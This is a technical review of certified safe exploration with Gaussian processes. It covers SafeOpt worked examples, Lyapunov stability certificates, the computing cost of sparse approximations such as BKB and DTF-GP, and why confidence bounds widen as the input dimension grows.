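# Scaling certified safe exploration beyond low-dimensional systems

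## What certified safe exploration guarantees and what it assumes

Safe exploration means learning about a system through experiments that do no harm. A robot that tunes its own controller has to try untested settings, some of which would crash it. In certified safe exploration, the learner may try a new setting or enter a new state only where there is a proof that a stated safety limit will hold. The proof rests on assumptions that the engineer writes down in advance. In nearly all cases, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability that the engineer picks. Researchers have flown drones this way and have replayed the method on recorded data from spinal cord therapy. Most of this work involves only a few unknown quantities because of how the guarantee works.

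### Two settings, two ways to count dimension

In parameter tuning, the learner runs a complete trial with fixed controller settings, scores it, and then picks the next settings. For example, a car's cruise control might have two gains, one for how strongly the engine reacts to a speed error and one for how strongly it reacts to an error that persists. A trial is one drive over a hill, and it is safe if the car never overshoots its set speed by more than 5 km/h. The unknown function maps the two gains to the overshoot, so its input dimension d is 2 no matter how complicated the car is.

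In dynamics learning, the unknown function maps the current state and control to the next state, so d is the number of state variables plus the number of control variables. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that must avoid obstacles and pass through a gate when the effect of air drag is not known in advance. The drone plans wide detours at first and tighter ones as its model improves.

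The two counts can differ greatly for the same machine. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) worked with a small quadrotor. Its state consists of position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, with three numbers each, and it takes four commands. Learning its full dynamics would mean learning twelve functions (one per state variable) of sixteen inputs. They tuned two controller parameters instead, so d was 2. Tuning keeps d small because the learner models only how the parameters affect a flight's score, not the underlying physics, but it then gets only one or two noisy numbers from each flight.

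### Gaussian processes from zero

Both settings need a way to predict an unknown function f at inputs nobody has tried, together with an honest margin of error. The usual tool is the Gaussian process (GP), a probabilistic model that treats the values of f at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. Before any data arrive, the model is the prior: a mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

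k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length-scale. Two inputs much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same value of f; two inputs several length-scales apart have almost nothing to do with each other. Berkenkamp and his co-authors set ℓ to 0.05 for two gains that could each range from −0.6 to 0.1, because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to alter performance a lot.

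Now suppose the learner has made T noisy measurements y₁, …, y_T at inputs x₁, …, x_T. Let K be the T × T matrix of kernel values between those inputs, k(x) the vector of kernel values between them and a new input x, λ the variance of the measurement noise and I the identity matrix. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior, which is again Gaussian:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

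The mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements, with nearby ones usually counting most. The variance σ²(x) starts at its prior value and drops near the data. Its formula does not contain y, so the GP's uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values. With a badly chosen kernel, the error margins can therefore stay narrow even when the data contradict them, which is why the assumptions below matter so much.

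### The confidence bound and what it rests on

A certificate needs more than a standard deviation. It needs a statement about the true function, at all inputs and at all times at once:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x and every T, with probability at least 1 − δ.

β is the confidence multiplier, which some papers write as β^½. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that f is fixed here and that the probability concerns only the noise in the data. They give three conditions in their review of the standard bounds.

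The kernel must be chosen so that f belongs to its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of weighted sums of kernel functions and the limits of such sums.

The guarantee assumes a known upper bound B on the RKHS norm of f. If f is a sum of kernel bumps with weights α₁, α₂, … at centres x₁, x₂, …, its squared norm is the sum of αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. When k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and |f(x)| can never exceed B. A function that varies over distances shorter than the length-scale needs large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel, so its norm is much larger than its height.

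The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some known standard deviation. Bounded noise meets this condition, but noise from a sensor that occasionally returns extreme readings may not.

The norm bound B is the hardest assumption to justify. An engineer can often say how fast a car's overshoot changes with a gain, but hardly anyone can state the RKHS norm of the overshoot function. Fiedler and colleagues call such a bound very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. To the best of their knowledge, every earlier implementation of the best-known algorithm in this field replaced the valid β with a rule of thumb and so lost the guarantee. A confidence bound can be derived without B by assuming that f is a random sample from the GP prior. However, δ then also covers the randomness of f, and the prior still has to be justified.

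### SafeOpt on a single gain

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, which aims to find the maximum of an unknown function without ever sampling an input whose value is below a threshold h. To start, it needs a safe seed, meaning at least one input known in advance to be safe.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) gives the simplest version, in which an input counts as safe if the lower confidence bound μ(x) − βσ(x) is at or above the threshold. Suppose one gain a can take values from 1.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.2, and a trial is safe if its score is at least 0. The prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the kernel is squared exponential with length-scale 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and β = 2, the value used on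 the quadrotor. An engineer knows that a = 2.0, the seed, is safe. Before any trial, the lower bound is 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 everywhere, so the seed is the only permitted choice.

The first trial, at a = 2.0, scores 1.5. The kernel value between a = 2.0 and a = 2.6 is exp(−0.18) = 0.835. At 2.6, the posterior mean is 0.835 × 1.5 / 1.01 = 1.24 and the variance is 1 − 0.835² / 1.01 = 0.31, which gives a standard deviation of 0.556. The lower bound is 1.24 − 2 × 0.556 = 0.13, just above the threshold, so 2.6 is safe. At the next gain, 2.8, the mean is 1.08 but the standard deviation is 0.69, so the lower bound is −0.30, below the threshold. By symmetry, the safe set now runs from 1.4 to 2.6.

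SafeOpt next chooses a query inside that set from two kinds of candidate. Maximizers are safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, so any of them could be the optimum. Expanders are safe inputs where a good result could certify inputs that are still outside the set. SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest confidence interval. Here the two ends of the set tie, and the learner queries 2.6.

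Suppose the second trial scores 1.8. The safe set then stretches up to 3.4, which has the widest interval and becomes the third query. It scores only 0.4. The lower bounds develop like this:

| Gain a | After trial 1 (a = 2.0, score 1.5) | After trial 2 (a = 2.6, score 1.8) | After trial 3 (a = 3.4, score 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| 2.0 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 2.6 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
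| 2.8 | −0.30 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| 3.4 | −1.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 3.6 | −1.51 | −0.31 | −0.29 |

After the third trial, the best guess for a = 3.6 is 0.03, slightly above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The learner does not try that point and instead queries a = 1.6, on the other side.

As the row for 1.4 shows, the low score at 3.4 pulls the whole curve down, so a gain that had passed no longer does. Sui and colleagues prevent this by intersecting each new confidence interval with all earlier ones, so that their safe set never shrinks. They also expand the set using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change with its input. If the lower bound at a safe x is ℓ(x), then any x′ with ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h is safe too. The worked example avoids L, whose value few engineers know, and Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the algorithm is still safe without it. The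 proof that the algorithm eventually explores everything it safely can is harder to extend to this version.

Under the assumptions above, SafeOpt guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every query is safe and that the learner knows a near-optimal input after a finite number of queries. Here, "near-optimal" is relative to the best input that a learner could reach from the seed by certified steps. If good gains lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will never find them, and neither will any other method that never queries unsafe inputs and relies only on this kind of smoothness.

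The original tests had few inputs. Sui and colleagues first used random functions on a two-dimensional 50 × 50 grid, then muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal cord injuries, with each electrode configuration described by four numbers. A third test, on film ratings, had 20 features per film, but it used a linear kernel, so the learner had to estimate only 20 weights. SafeOpt occasionally made unsafe recommendations in the third test, though far less often than an algorithm with no safety rule.

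### Joint and per-step safety

"Safe with high probability" can mean two different things. Joint safety means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the whole run is unsafe. SafeOpt's theorem guarantees joint safety for a run of any length. Per-step safety means that each trial is safe with a set probability, so the chance of at least one unsafe trial can grow as the run gets longer.

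The worked example used β = 2. A Gaussian variable has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below its mean. If a run had 30 trials, each exactly on the edge of the safe set, and the errors were independent, the run would have about a one-half chance of no violation. Real runs are safer because many trials lie well inside the set, but two standard deviations still doesn't mean 95% safety for the whole experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant β roughly bounds the failure probability per iteration, and that they chose it because the theoretical value may be impractically conservative.

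In the bounds that Fiedler and colleagues review, β is always at least the norm of f, and the rest of the formula depends on the noise and the amount of data. Under the example's kernel, any function that takes the values 1.5, 1.8 and 0.4 at the gains 2.0, 2.6 and 3.4 has a norm of at least 2.46. β = 2 is therefore too small, and the toy run was never certified in the joint sense, even though nothing in the table looks wrong. With β = 3, the first safe set would have run only from 1.6 to 2.4.

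The rule of thumb worked well in the quadrotor experiments. In one, the learner tuned a linear controller over 30 flights and never fell below the performance threshold. Another experiment showed a problem that no choice of β can fix. The engineers first defined safety as a minimum tracking performance, and the learner moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which tracked well in principle but amplified sensor noise until the vehicle crashed. After they added a second constraint, a maximum rotation rate of 0.5 radians per second, the learner stopped before any violation. The certificate covers only the constraints as written, so engineers have to judge whether those constraints capture what people mean by a crash.

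### Stability: the Lyapunov function of a pendulum

When the learner controls a system while learning its dynamics, safety depends on the whole trajectory, because a state that is harmless in itself can lead to a fall a second later. The Lyapunov function is a classic tool from control theory for this problem, and it can be illustrated with a pendulum.

One example is a pendulum balanced upright, with a motor at its pivot. Let θ be the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity, in units chosen so that gravity, length and mass drop out. With motor torque u, the angular acceleration is sin θ + u. The controller applies u = −2θ − 2ω, which opposes both tilt and speed. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the controlled pendulum returns to upright and stays there.

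A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. It is modeled on energy, which a hanging pendulum with friction loses until it rests. Energy itself does not quite qualify because the loss stops for an instant at the top of each swing, where the speed is zero. Adding a term with the product of the angle θ and the angular velocity ω fixes this. For the upright pendulum, V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω² works.

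The decrease condition is that V must be falling at every state, other than the target, where V(x) ≤ c. For a system that moves in steps, with next state f(x, u) and controller u = π(x), it reads

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 with V(x) ≤ c.

If the decrease condition holds throughout the set where V ≤ c, a trajectory that starts in the set can never leave it, because V would have to rise. Under mild continuity conditions, the trajectory must also converge to the target, so the set lies inside the region of attraction. The argument fails if the condition is violated at even one state in the set.

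Suppose the motor can deliver only half the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Then a pendulum released at rest beyond 30 degrees falls whatever the controller does. The function V above equals 2θ² + (θ + ω)², so |θ + ω| ≤ 0.25 inside the ellipse V ≤ 0.0625. There, the controller stays within the motor's torque limit and the decrease condition holds. For a pendulum at rest, the ellipse ends at about 8 degrees. The true region of attraction may well be larger than this certified part.

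Everything above assumes that f is known. When a GP supplies the dynamics, the decrease condition has to hold for every function inside the confidence band, since any of them might be the true one. Even for this small pendulum, the band has three inputs: angle, speed and torque. Prajapat and colleagues apply the same worst-case reasoning without a Lyapunov function. Their drone executes a plan only if, under every dynamics model in the band, the plan respects all constraints and ends in a known safe set. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at all time steps jointly. Their method needs no resets between trials.

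### Why the examples are small

In a later revision of their paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues described their tuning method as "mostly applicable to low-dimensional problems". They attributed this to the computation needed to choose the next query and the difficulty of defining a suitable GP prior when there are many inputs.

Certified safe exploration is hard to scale to larger systems for four reasons. First, the posterior formulas require solving a linear system as large as the data set, so the computation needed for inference grows quickly with T. Second, the bounds widen because β increases with the most information that T measurements could provide about f under the chosen kernel, which grows with T and steeply with d. Third, the safe set extends only a fraction of a length-scale around each measurement, so a measurement that certifies a sizable part of a one-dimensional domain would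 certify almost none of a high-dimensional one. Fourth, a decrease condition that must hold at every state takes far more computation to verify point by point as the number of state variables grows.

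## The computing cost of Gaussian processes and what approximations do to the guarantee

Both posterior formulas contain the inverse of the T × T matrix K + λI. Software factorises this matrix as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal, and solves triangular systems with L instead of forming the inverse. To compute an entry of L in column j, the algorithm subtracts a sum of j − 1 products. L has about T²/2 entries and the average sum has about T/3 terms, so the factorisation takes about T³/6 multiplications and as many subtractions, or T³/3 operations in total.

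| | Formula | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the matrix in double precision | 8T² bytes | 0.8 GB | 80 GB |
| Operations for one factorisation | T³/3 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Operations to add one measurement | T² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

A processor that does 10¹¹ operations a second takes about 3 seconds to do the factorisation for 10,000 measurements and about 55 minutes for 100,000. Fitting the length-scales multiplies this time, because the usual method searches for the values that make the observed data most probable and repeats the factorisation for every value it tries. If the length-scales stay fixed, a new measurement only adds a row to L, which takes about T² operations.

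Predicting the mean at one input then takes about T operations, but predicting the standard deviation takes about T² because it needs another triangular solve. A safe learner needs the standard deviation at every input it might certify. Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching*, count at least A·T² operations to choose among A candidates after T measurements, and A·T³ over a whole run. According to Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2020), in *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification*, this much computation is prohibitive beyond a few thousand evaluations.

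In these counts, the input dimension d directly affects only the time needed to evaluate the kernel, but it also increases the number of measurements, T. If the domain is five length-scales wide along each input and the learner takes one measurement in every cell one length-scale wide, it needs 5^d measurements: 125 for three inputs, 15,625 for six and about 390,000 for eight. Each extra input multiplies T by 5 and the factorisation time by 125. Noise increases T further, because the learner has to measure the same region many times before its error margins become narrow.

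### Inducing points and an unsafe shortcut

A sparse GP summarises the data through m chosen inputs, known as inducing points, with m much smaller than T. Let K_S be the m × m matrix of kernel values between the inducing points and k_S(x) the vector of kernel values between them and an input x. The method turns every input into m numbers, or features:

z(x) = K_S^(−1/2) k_S(x).

The product z(x)ᵀz(x′) equals k(x, x′) exactly if x or x′ is an inducing point and approximates it elsewhere. Stacking the features of all T measurements gives a T × m matrix Z. The GP is now an ordinary linear regression on m features, with

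V = ZᵀZ + λI and μ̃(x) = z(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ Zᵀ y.

V is an m × m matrix, whereas the exact method uses a T × T matrix. Building V takes about T·m² operations, and factorising it takes about m³/3. With T = 100,000 and m = 500, the total is roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 13,000 times fewer than the exact method needs, and V fits into 2 MB.

The simplest sparse model, the subset of regressors, treats the m features as the whole model and computes the variance as λ z(x)ᵀV⁻¹z(x). Far from every inducing point, the kernel values in k_S(x) approach zero, so the features and the variance do too. In an exact GP, the variance returns to its prior value there.

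The one-gain example from the previous section shows the consequence. Suppose that after the first trial, at a = 2.0 with a score of 1.5, the only inducing point is a = 2.0, which is the best choice because it is also the only measurement. If k is the kernel value between a gain and 2.0, the sparse mean at that gain is 1.485k, the same as the exact mean, but the standard deviation is only 0.0995k. With β = 2, the lower bound is about 1.29k, which is positive everywhere. At a = 4.0 the sparse lower bound is 0.17, whereas the exact one is −1.78. After a single trial, the learner would certify the entire range from 1.0 to 4.0, including gains near 3.6, which the earlier run avoided and where its best guess was 0.03. It could therefore run an unsafe trial that it had certified as safe.

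The repair is to add back the part of the prior variance that the features miss:

σ̃²(x) = k(x, x) − z(x)ᵀz(x) + λ z(x)ᵀV⁻¹z(x).

In the example, this restores the exact variance at every gain. The formula is known as the deterministic training conditional. Calandriello and colleagues note that it does not correspond to any true GP posterior, so the usual GP theory does not automatically cover it. A poor choice of inducing points also distorts the mean, which the added variance does not correct. A certificate therefore needs a proof about the approximation itself.

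### Inducing points with proved bounds

Calandriello and his co-authors gave such a proof in 2019 for the budgeted kernelized bandits (BKB) algorithm. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy payoff. BKB searches for the option with the highest payoff and has no safety limit, but it relies on the same confidence bounds as SafeOpt.

BKB rebuilds its set of inducing points after every trial. It includes each input measured so far with probability q σ̃²(x)/λ, where σ̃ is the current approximate standard deviation and q is a constant. Isolated measurements are therefore likely to be included, while most of those with many neighbours are left out. The set's size scales with the effective rank of the kernel matrix, the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹, which is roughly the number of independent features that the data can determine.

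For a run of known length T, two statements hold with high probability. The approximate variance stays within a constant factor of the exact one at every trial and every input. The factor is (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), so an accuracy setting of ε = 1/2 gives a factor of 3. The second statement concerns the unknown function, viewed as a vector of weights in the RKHS: this vector lies in a computable ellipsoid around the estimate at every trial. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ellipsoid implies

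|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ β̃ σ̃(x) for all x at once.

The proof allows each query to depend on all earlier results and does not use BKB's rule for picking queries. A safe learner could therefore replace the exact lower bound with μ̃ − β̃σ̃ and keep a joint guarantee.

Its bounds would be wider, however. The norm bound B has coefficient 1 in the exact GP's multiplier and 1 + 1/√(1 − ε) in BKB's, which is 2.41 for ε = 1/2. If B = 3 in the one-gain example, the exact GP's norm term is 3, and a multiplier of 3 still certified two gains on each side of the seed. BKB's norm term alone is 7.2, and at that value even the nearest neighbours, 1.8 and 2.2, fail the test, so the learner never leaves its seed on this grid, although the certificate is valid.

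The constants also reduce the savings. With ε = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the theorem requires q to be at least about 980. For evenly spread data, the number of inducing points is roughly q times the effective rank, so BKB saves little unless the effective rank is well below 10. At T = 100,000, that threshold rises to about 90. The savings look much better asymptotically, because the effective rank for the squared exponential kernel grows at most like (log T)^(d+1).

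Rebuilding the inducing set after every trial makes BKB's total run time grow with T². Batch BKB (BBKB), introduced in 2020, keeps the set fixed for a batch of trials and rebuilds it only when the sum of approximate variances at the inputs chosen since the last rebuild passes a threshold. Calandriello and colleagues proved that the number of rebuilds grows no faster than the effective rank, so the run time is close to linear in T. At the start of each batch, the approximate variance is within a factor of 3 of the exact variance at every input. Within a batch, the algorithm multiplies β̃ by the threshold so that the bounds remain valid while it waits for results.

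The BBKB experiments ran for 10,000 trials on two regression data sets with 8 inputs and on a list of 12,416 neural network designs, each described by 19 numbers. On the two regression sets, BBKB had the lowest regret (the total shortfall from the best option) of the methods tested and took a fraction of their time. Most safe exploration experiments have far fewer inputs. But the algorithm chose from a finite list and could try anything on it, so the runs show that the computation scales but don't show that a safe set would grow.

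Vakili, Scarlett and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Sparse Approximation Methods in Kernel-Based Learning*, take a different route, with a multiplier that does not contain the information gain. At one fixed input, with probability at least 1 − δ for each side of the interval, their bound uses

β = (2 + √(λ_max/λ)) B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(1/δ)),

where R bounds the noise and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the exact and the approximate kernel matrix. A good set of inducing points keeps λ_max at or below λ, and the coefficient of B is then at most 3. They extend the bound to all inputs at once by covering the domain with a fine grid, which widens the interval. One of the extra terms adds 2/√T to the standard deviation everywhere. After 100 measurements, that is 0.2, twice the standard deviation of the noise in the one-gain example.

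The main obstacle for safe exploration is the condition that the measured inputs and the inducing points be independent of the noise. SafeOpt violates this condition at every step, because noisy scores determine which gains count as safe and hence where the learner goes next. Vakili and colleagues state that their intervals do not apply to BKB for this reason. Their own optimisation algorithm works in batches. Within a batch, it picks inputs by their variance, which does not depend on the scores, and it computes the new bounds without any data from earlier batches. A safe learner could do the same by keeping its safe set fixed during each batch and enlarging it only at the end. It would still need the old data, or the old intervals, to certify trials while the new batch is small.

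### A fixed grid of waves

Inducing points depend on the data. The alternative is to choose the features in advance. A stationary kernel, one that depends only on the difference x − x′, is a weighted mixture of cosine waves:

k(x, x′) = ∫ S(ω) cos(2πω·(x − x′)) dω.

The weight S(ω) is the kernel's spectral density. For the squared exponential kernel it is a Gaussian curve, so high-frequency waves have almost no weight. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, each frequency contributes two features, a cosine and a sine. Using finitely many frequencies therefore turns the GP into a linear regression, as inducing points do.

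The best-known version, random Fourier features, draws the frequencies at random from S. Like the subset of regressors, it can underestimate the variance badly, and avoiding this could take an impractically large number of features. In 2018, Mutný and Krause chose the frequencies by numerical integration and proved that the error was negligible, but the computation their method requires contains a factor of 2^d.

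Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, designed the deterministic trigonometric feature GP (DTF-GP) for safe control. It learns g, the difference between a nominal physics model and the true dynamics, from noisy state transitions. Frequencies lie on a fixed grid, ω = (q₁/p₁, …, q_d/p_d), where each q_j is an integer and p_j is a chosen period, somewhat longer than the domain along input j. Each grid frequency has the weight

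w_q = C exp(−Σ_j a_j q_j²/p_j²),

where C plays the role of the prior variance and the a_j play the role of the squared length-scales. The method keeps all frequencies with Σ_j a_j q_j²/p_j² ≤ r², which form an ellipsoid around zero. The vectors q and −q give the same pair of waves, so only one of them is needed. With Q such frequencies and one constant feature, the model has M = 2Q + 1 features. No random draw or optimisation of frequencies is involved.

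The variance formula, λ φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x) with the feature vector φ(x), has the same form as the dangerous one above. But since cos² + sin² = 1, the waves do not fade with distance from the data, and the prior variance is the same everywhere. What remains is the error from the discarded waves, which no amount of data can remove. The theorem accounts for it explicitly. With Pg denoting g with its discarded waves removed, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs and all T at once:

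|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |g(x) − Pg(x)| + β σ(x),

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + ΦᵀΦ/λ) / δ)) + (1/√λ) ‖Φᵀ(Pg − g)‖.

Here Φ is the T × M matrix of features, the last norm is weighted by V⁻¹, and Pg − g stands for its values at the measured inputs. The first two parts of β match the exact GP's multiplier, except that the feature matrix replaces the kernel matrix.

The two extra error terms are |g(x) − Pg(x)|, the contribution of the missing waves at x, and the last part of β, which covers their effect on the measurements. The first is at most 2B times the square root of the total discarded weight, which for the squared exponential kernel reduces to a one-dimensional integral that can be computed numerically. If e is this bound, the last part of β is at most e√(T/λ). This limit grows with the amount of data if r stays fixed, so a longer run needs a smaller e and more features.

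The theorem needs only the constants that the exact GP needs, B and the noise level R, but it applies to a different class of functions. A function built from grid frequencies repeats with period p_j along each input, and physical model errors generally do not. The paper bounds the resulting mismatch by a quantity proportional to exp(−(p − W)²/2ℓ²), for a domain of width W and length-scale ℓ. With p = 1.2W, as in the experiments, the exponential factor is 0.0003 if the length-scale is a twentieth of the domain width, but 0.14 if it is a tenth. The confidence bound has no term for this mismatch, so strictly the certificate covers only functions in the periodic class.

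All the expensive operations now depend on M. After one pass through the data, fitting the length-scales takes on the order of M³ operations per value tried, compared with T³ for the exact GP. Adding a measurement takes M² operations, compared with T².

### Safety for a pendulum

Jagdt and colleagues use the bound in SafeMPC, an existing scheme for model predictive control. In this kind of control, the controller plans a few steps ahead, applies the start of the plan and plans again. Like the drone planner of Prajapat and colleagues, SafeMPC accepts only plans that are safe under every dynamics model in the confidence band. It checks this using sets that must contain the true state at each future step, and the last set has to lie where a known backup controller keeps the system safe. Constructing these sets also uses a Lipschitz constant for g.

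If a feasible plan exists at the start, joint safety is guaranteed: the system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − n_x δ, where n_x is the number of state variables. The factor n_x appears because each state variable has its own GP, and each GP's bounds may fail with probability δ. The experiments used δ = 0.05 and two state variables, so the guarantee is 90% rather than 95%. With the quadrotor's 12 state variables, δ = 0.05 would guarantee only 40%, and a 95% guarantee would need δ of about 0.004. Since δ enters β only inside a logarithm and a square root, the smaller δ widens the bounds only moderately.

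The test was a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. Its state is the angle and angular velocity, and torque is the only input, so d = 3. The nominal model was linear and used a mass of 0.149 kg. The researchers chose r so that the proved limit e on the missing waves was 1% of the noise's standard deviation. With 400 measurements, the last part of β is then at most 0.2, compared with B = 20. It could reach 1 at 10,000 measurements and 10 at a million.

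In the exploration runs, the learner drove the pendulum continuously towards states with high uncertainty. Over 50 random seeds, DTF-GP gathered about as much information as the exact GP for every initial data set size. The plotted trajectories covered similar regions and respected the constraints. In the speed runs, the simulator reset the pendulum after each step and the model was updated with every new measurement. Averaged over 100 seeds, DTF-GP's time per step barely changed with the amount of initial data, while the exact GP's rose, so DTF-GP was faster on the larger data sets. Its times varied more between runs because the fitted length-scales determine how many frequencies are needed to meet the error target.

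Several conditions were easier than they would be on a real machine. The researchers estimated B from noise-free samples of the function the learner had to learn. They fitted the length-scales to the initial data, although the theorem takes the kernel as given. They kept the model fixed during the continuous runs, which therefore tested where the controller went but not whether it could learn on the way.

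The function was also simple. The pendulum's angular acceleration is (G/l) sin θ + u/(ml²), where G is the acceleration due to gravity, and the nominal model replaces sin θ with θ. The difference between the two is a nonlinear function of the angle plus a small linear term in the torque, and the kernel's separate linear part represents the linear term exactly. Apart from the effect of discrete time steps, the waves only had to describe a function of the angle, so the test gives little evidence about functions that are nonlinear in all three inputs.

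### From samples to dimension

The ellipsoid shows how M depends on d. The number of integer vectors q inside it is close to its volume, and each pair ±q yields two features, so

M ≈ v_d · r^d · (p₁/√a₁) · … · (p_d/√a_d),

where v_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. For the squared exponential kernel, a_j = 2π²ℓ_j². Let the domain again be five length-scales wide along each input, with periods 1.2 times as long. Each factor p_j/√a_j is then 1.35. With r = 5, which drops frequencies whose weight is below e⁻²⁵ of the largest, the counts are as follows.

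| Inputs d | Features M | Memory for the M × M matrix | Measurements at one per cell, 5^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 kB | 5 |
| 2 | about 140 | 0.2 MB | 25 |
| 3 | about 1,300 | 13 MB | 125 |
| 4 | about 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 625 |
| 6 | about 490,000 | 1.9 TB | 15,625 |

With four inputs, the feature matrix is as large as the kernel matrix of an exact GP with 10,000 measurements. With six, it no longer fits on ordinary hardware. These figures are optimistic, because the radius that the proved error bound requires also grows with d.

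In every row, M is larger than the number of measurements needed to visit each cell once. DTF-GP therefore saves computation only if the learner visits each cell repeatedly, about 10 times with three inputs and about 30 times with six. Jagdt and colleagues see its practical use in settings with much noise or very high confidence levels, where a learner needs many measurements of the same region. It removes a real obstacle there, but it does not make systems with many inputs feasible unless the function varies so slowly along most inputs that a few frequencies suffice.

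### Earlier uniform bounds

Jagdt and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no existing scalable GP method offers uniform uncertainty bounds. They also say that only pointwise error bounds exist for inducing points. Results in the bandit literature contradict this. BKB, published in 2019, uses inducing points and constructs an ellipsoid that contains the unknown function with high probability throughout the run. This bounds the function at every input simultaneously, even when the learner chooses its data adaptively. BBKB uses the same kind of bound but rebuilds its approximation less often. Vakili and colleagues stated a bound for all inputs in 2022, though only for data chosen independently of the noise. The DTF-GP paper cites none of these three papers.

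| Method | Valid at all inputs at once | Valid for adaptively chosen data | Number of features follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of regressors | no, variance can vanish | no | the user's choice |
| BKB | yes | yes | effective rank of the data |
| BBKB | yes | yes | effective rank of the data |
| Vakili and colleagues | yes, with an added margin | only batch by batch | effective rank of the data |
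| DTF-GP | yes, for periodic functions | yes | size and dimension of the domain |

DTF-GP's new elements are narrower but useful in control. Its features never change, so a controller can update the model with a fixed amount of work at each step. BKB rebuilds its inducing points by random sampling and must be given the length of the run in advance. DTF-GP's bound also stays close to the exact one when M is large enough, whereas the B term in BKB's multiplier is at least twice the exact one, however accurate the approximation. This matters more for a safety certificate than for optimisation, where a constant factor only slows the search.

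BKB has the advantage when the data occupy a small part of a large domain. A robot that follows a controller u = π(x) visits state–control pairs on a surface whose dimension is at most that of the state, and often on a much thinner set. The effective rank depends only on the region visited, while DTF-GP uses features to cover the whole box. A safe learner stays close to its seed for a long time, so inducing points placed on the visited data should need fewer features than a grid over the box. But BKB's bounds would first have to become much tighter, because otherwise the safe set may not grow at all, as the one-gain example shows.

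## How confidence bounds widen as the input dimension grows

Confidence bounds widen as the input dimension d grows, even with unlimited computing power. The certified interval extends βσ(x) to each side of the GP's mean, and β has to grow with the amount of information the data could provide about the unknown function. That amount rises steeply with d.

### Two formulas for the multiplier

Most analyses of SafeOpt rely on a multiplier that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017. Fiedler and colleagues give it as

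β = B + R √(2(γ_{T−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where B bounds the RKHS norm, R bounds the noise and γ_{T−1} is the maximum information gain after T − 1 measurements. The formula requires λ, the noise variance in the posterior formulas, to be at least 1. B covers what the function might do between the data points. The rest covers the noise, which can mislead the estimate in as many independent directions as the data determine. The bound has to hold for all of them at once, so γ appears in it.

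Nobody can easily compute γ, because it is a maximum over all possible sets of inputs. Another formula uses only the inputs that the learner measured. Jagdt and colleagues state it for an exact GP as

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

This version works for any positive λ, and the software can evaluate it after every trial once the engineer supplies B and R. Fiedler and colleagues trace it to Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis and say that machine learning researchers have rarely used it.

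In the one-gain example, a valid multiplier leaves the learner fewer gains to try. Take λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 3. After the first trial, K is 1 and the determinant is 101, so β = 3 + 3.26 = 6.26. The lower bound is then 0.07 at a = 2.2 and −1.10 at a = 2.4. The learner may try gains from 1.8 to 2.2, whereas β = 2 allowed 1.4 to 2.6. For the three gains measured in the example, β would be 7.2. Fiedler and colleagues report that the computable bounds are often not much larger than the usual rules of thumb, but here β is more than three times as large.

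*Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) uses a result by Flynn and Reeb to put both terms under one root:

β = √(B² + (2R²/λ)(γ_T + ln(1/δ))).

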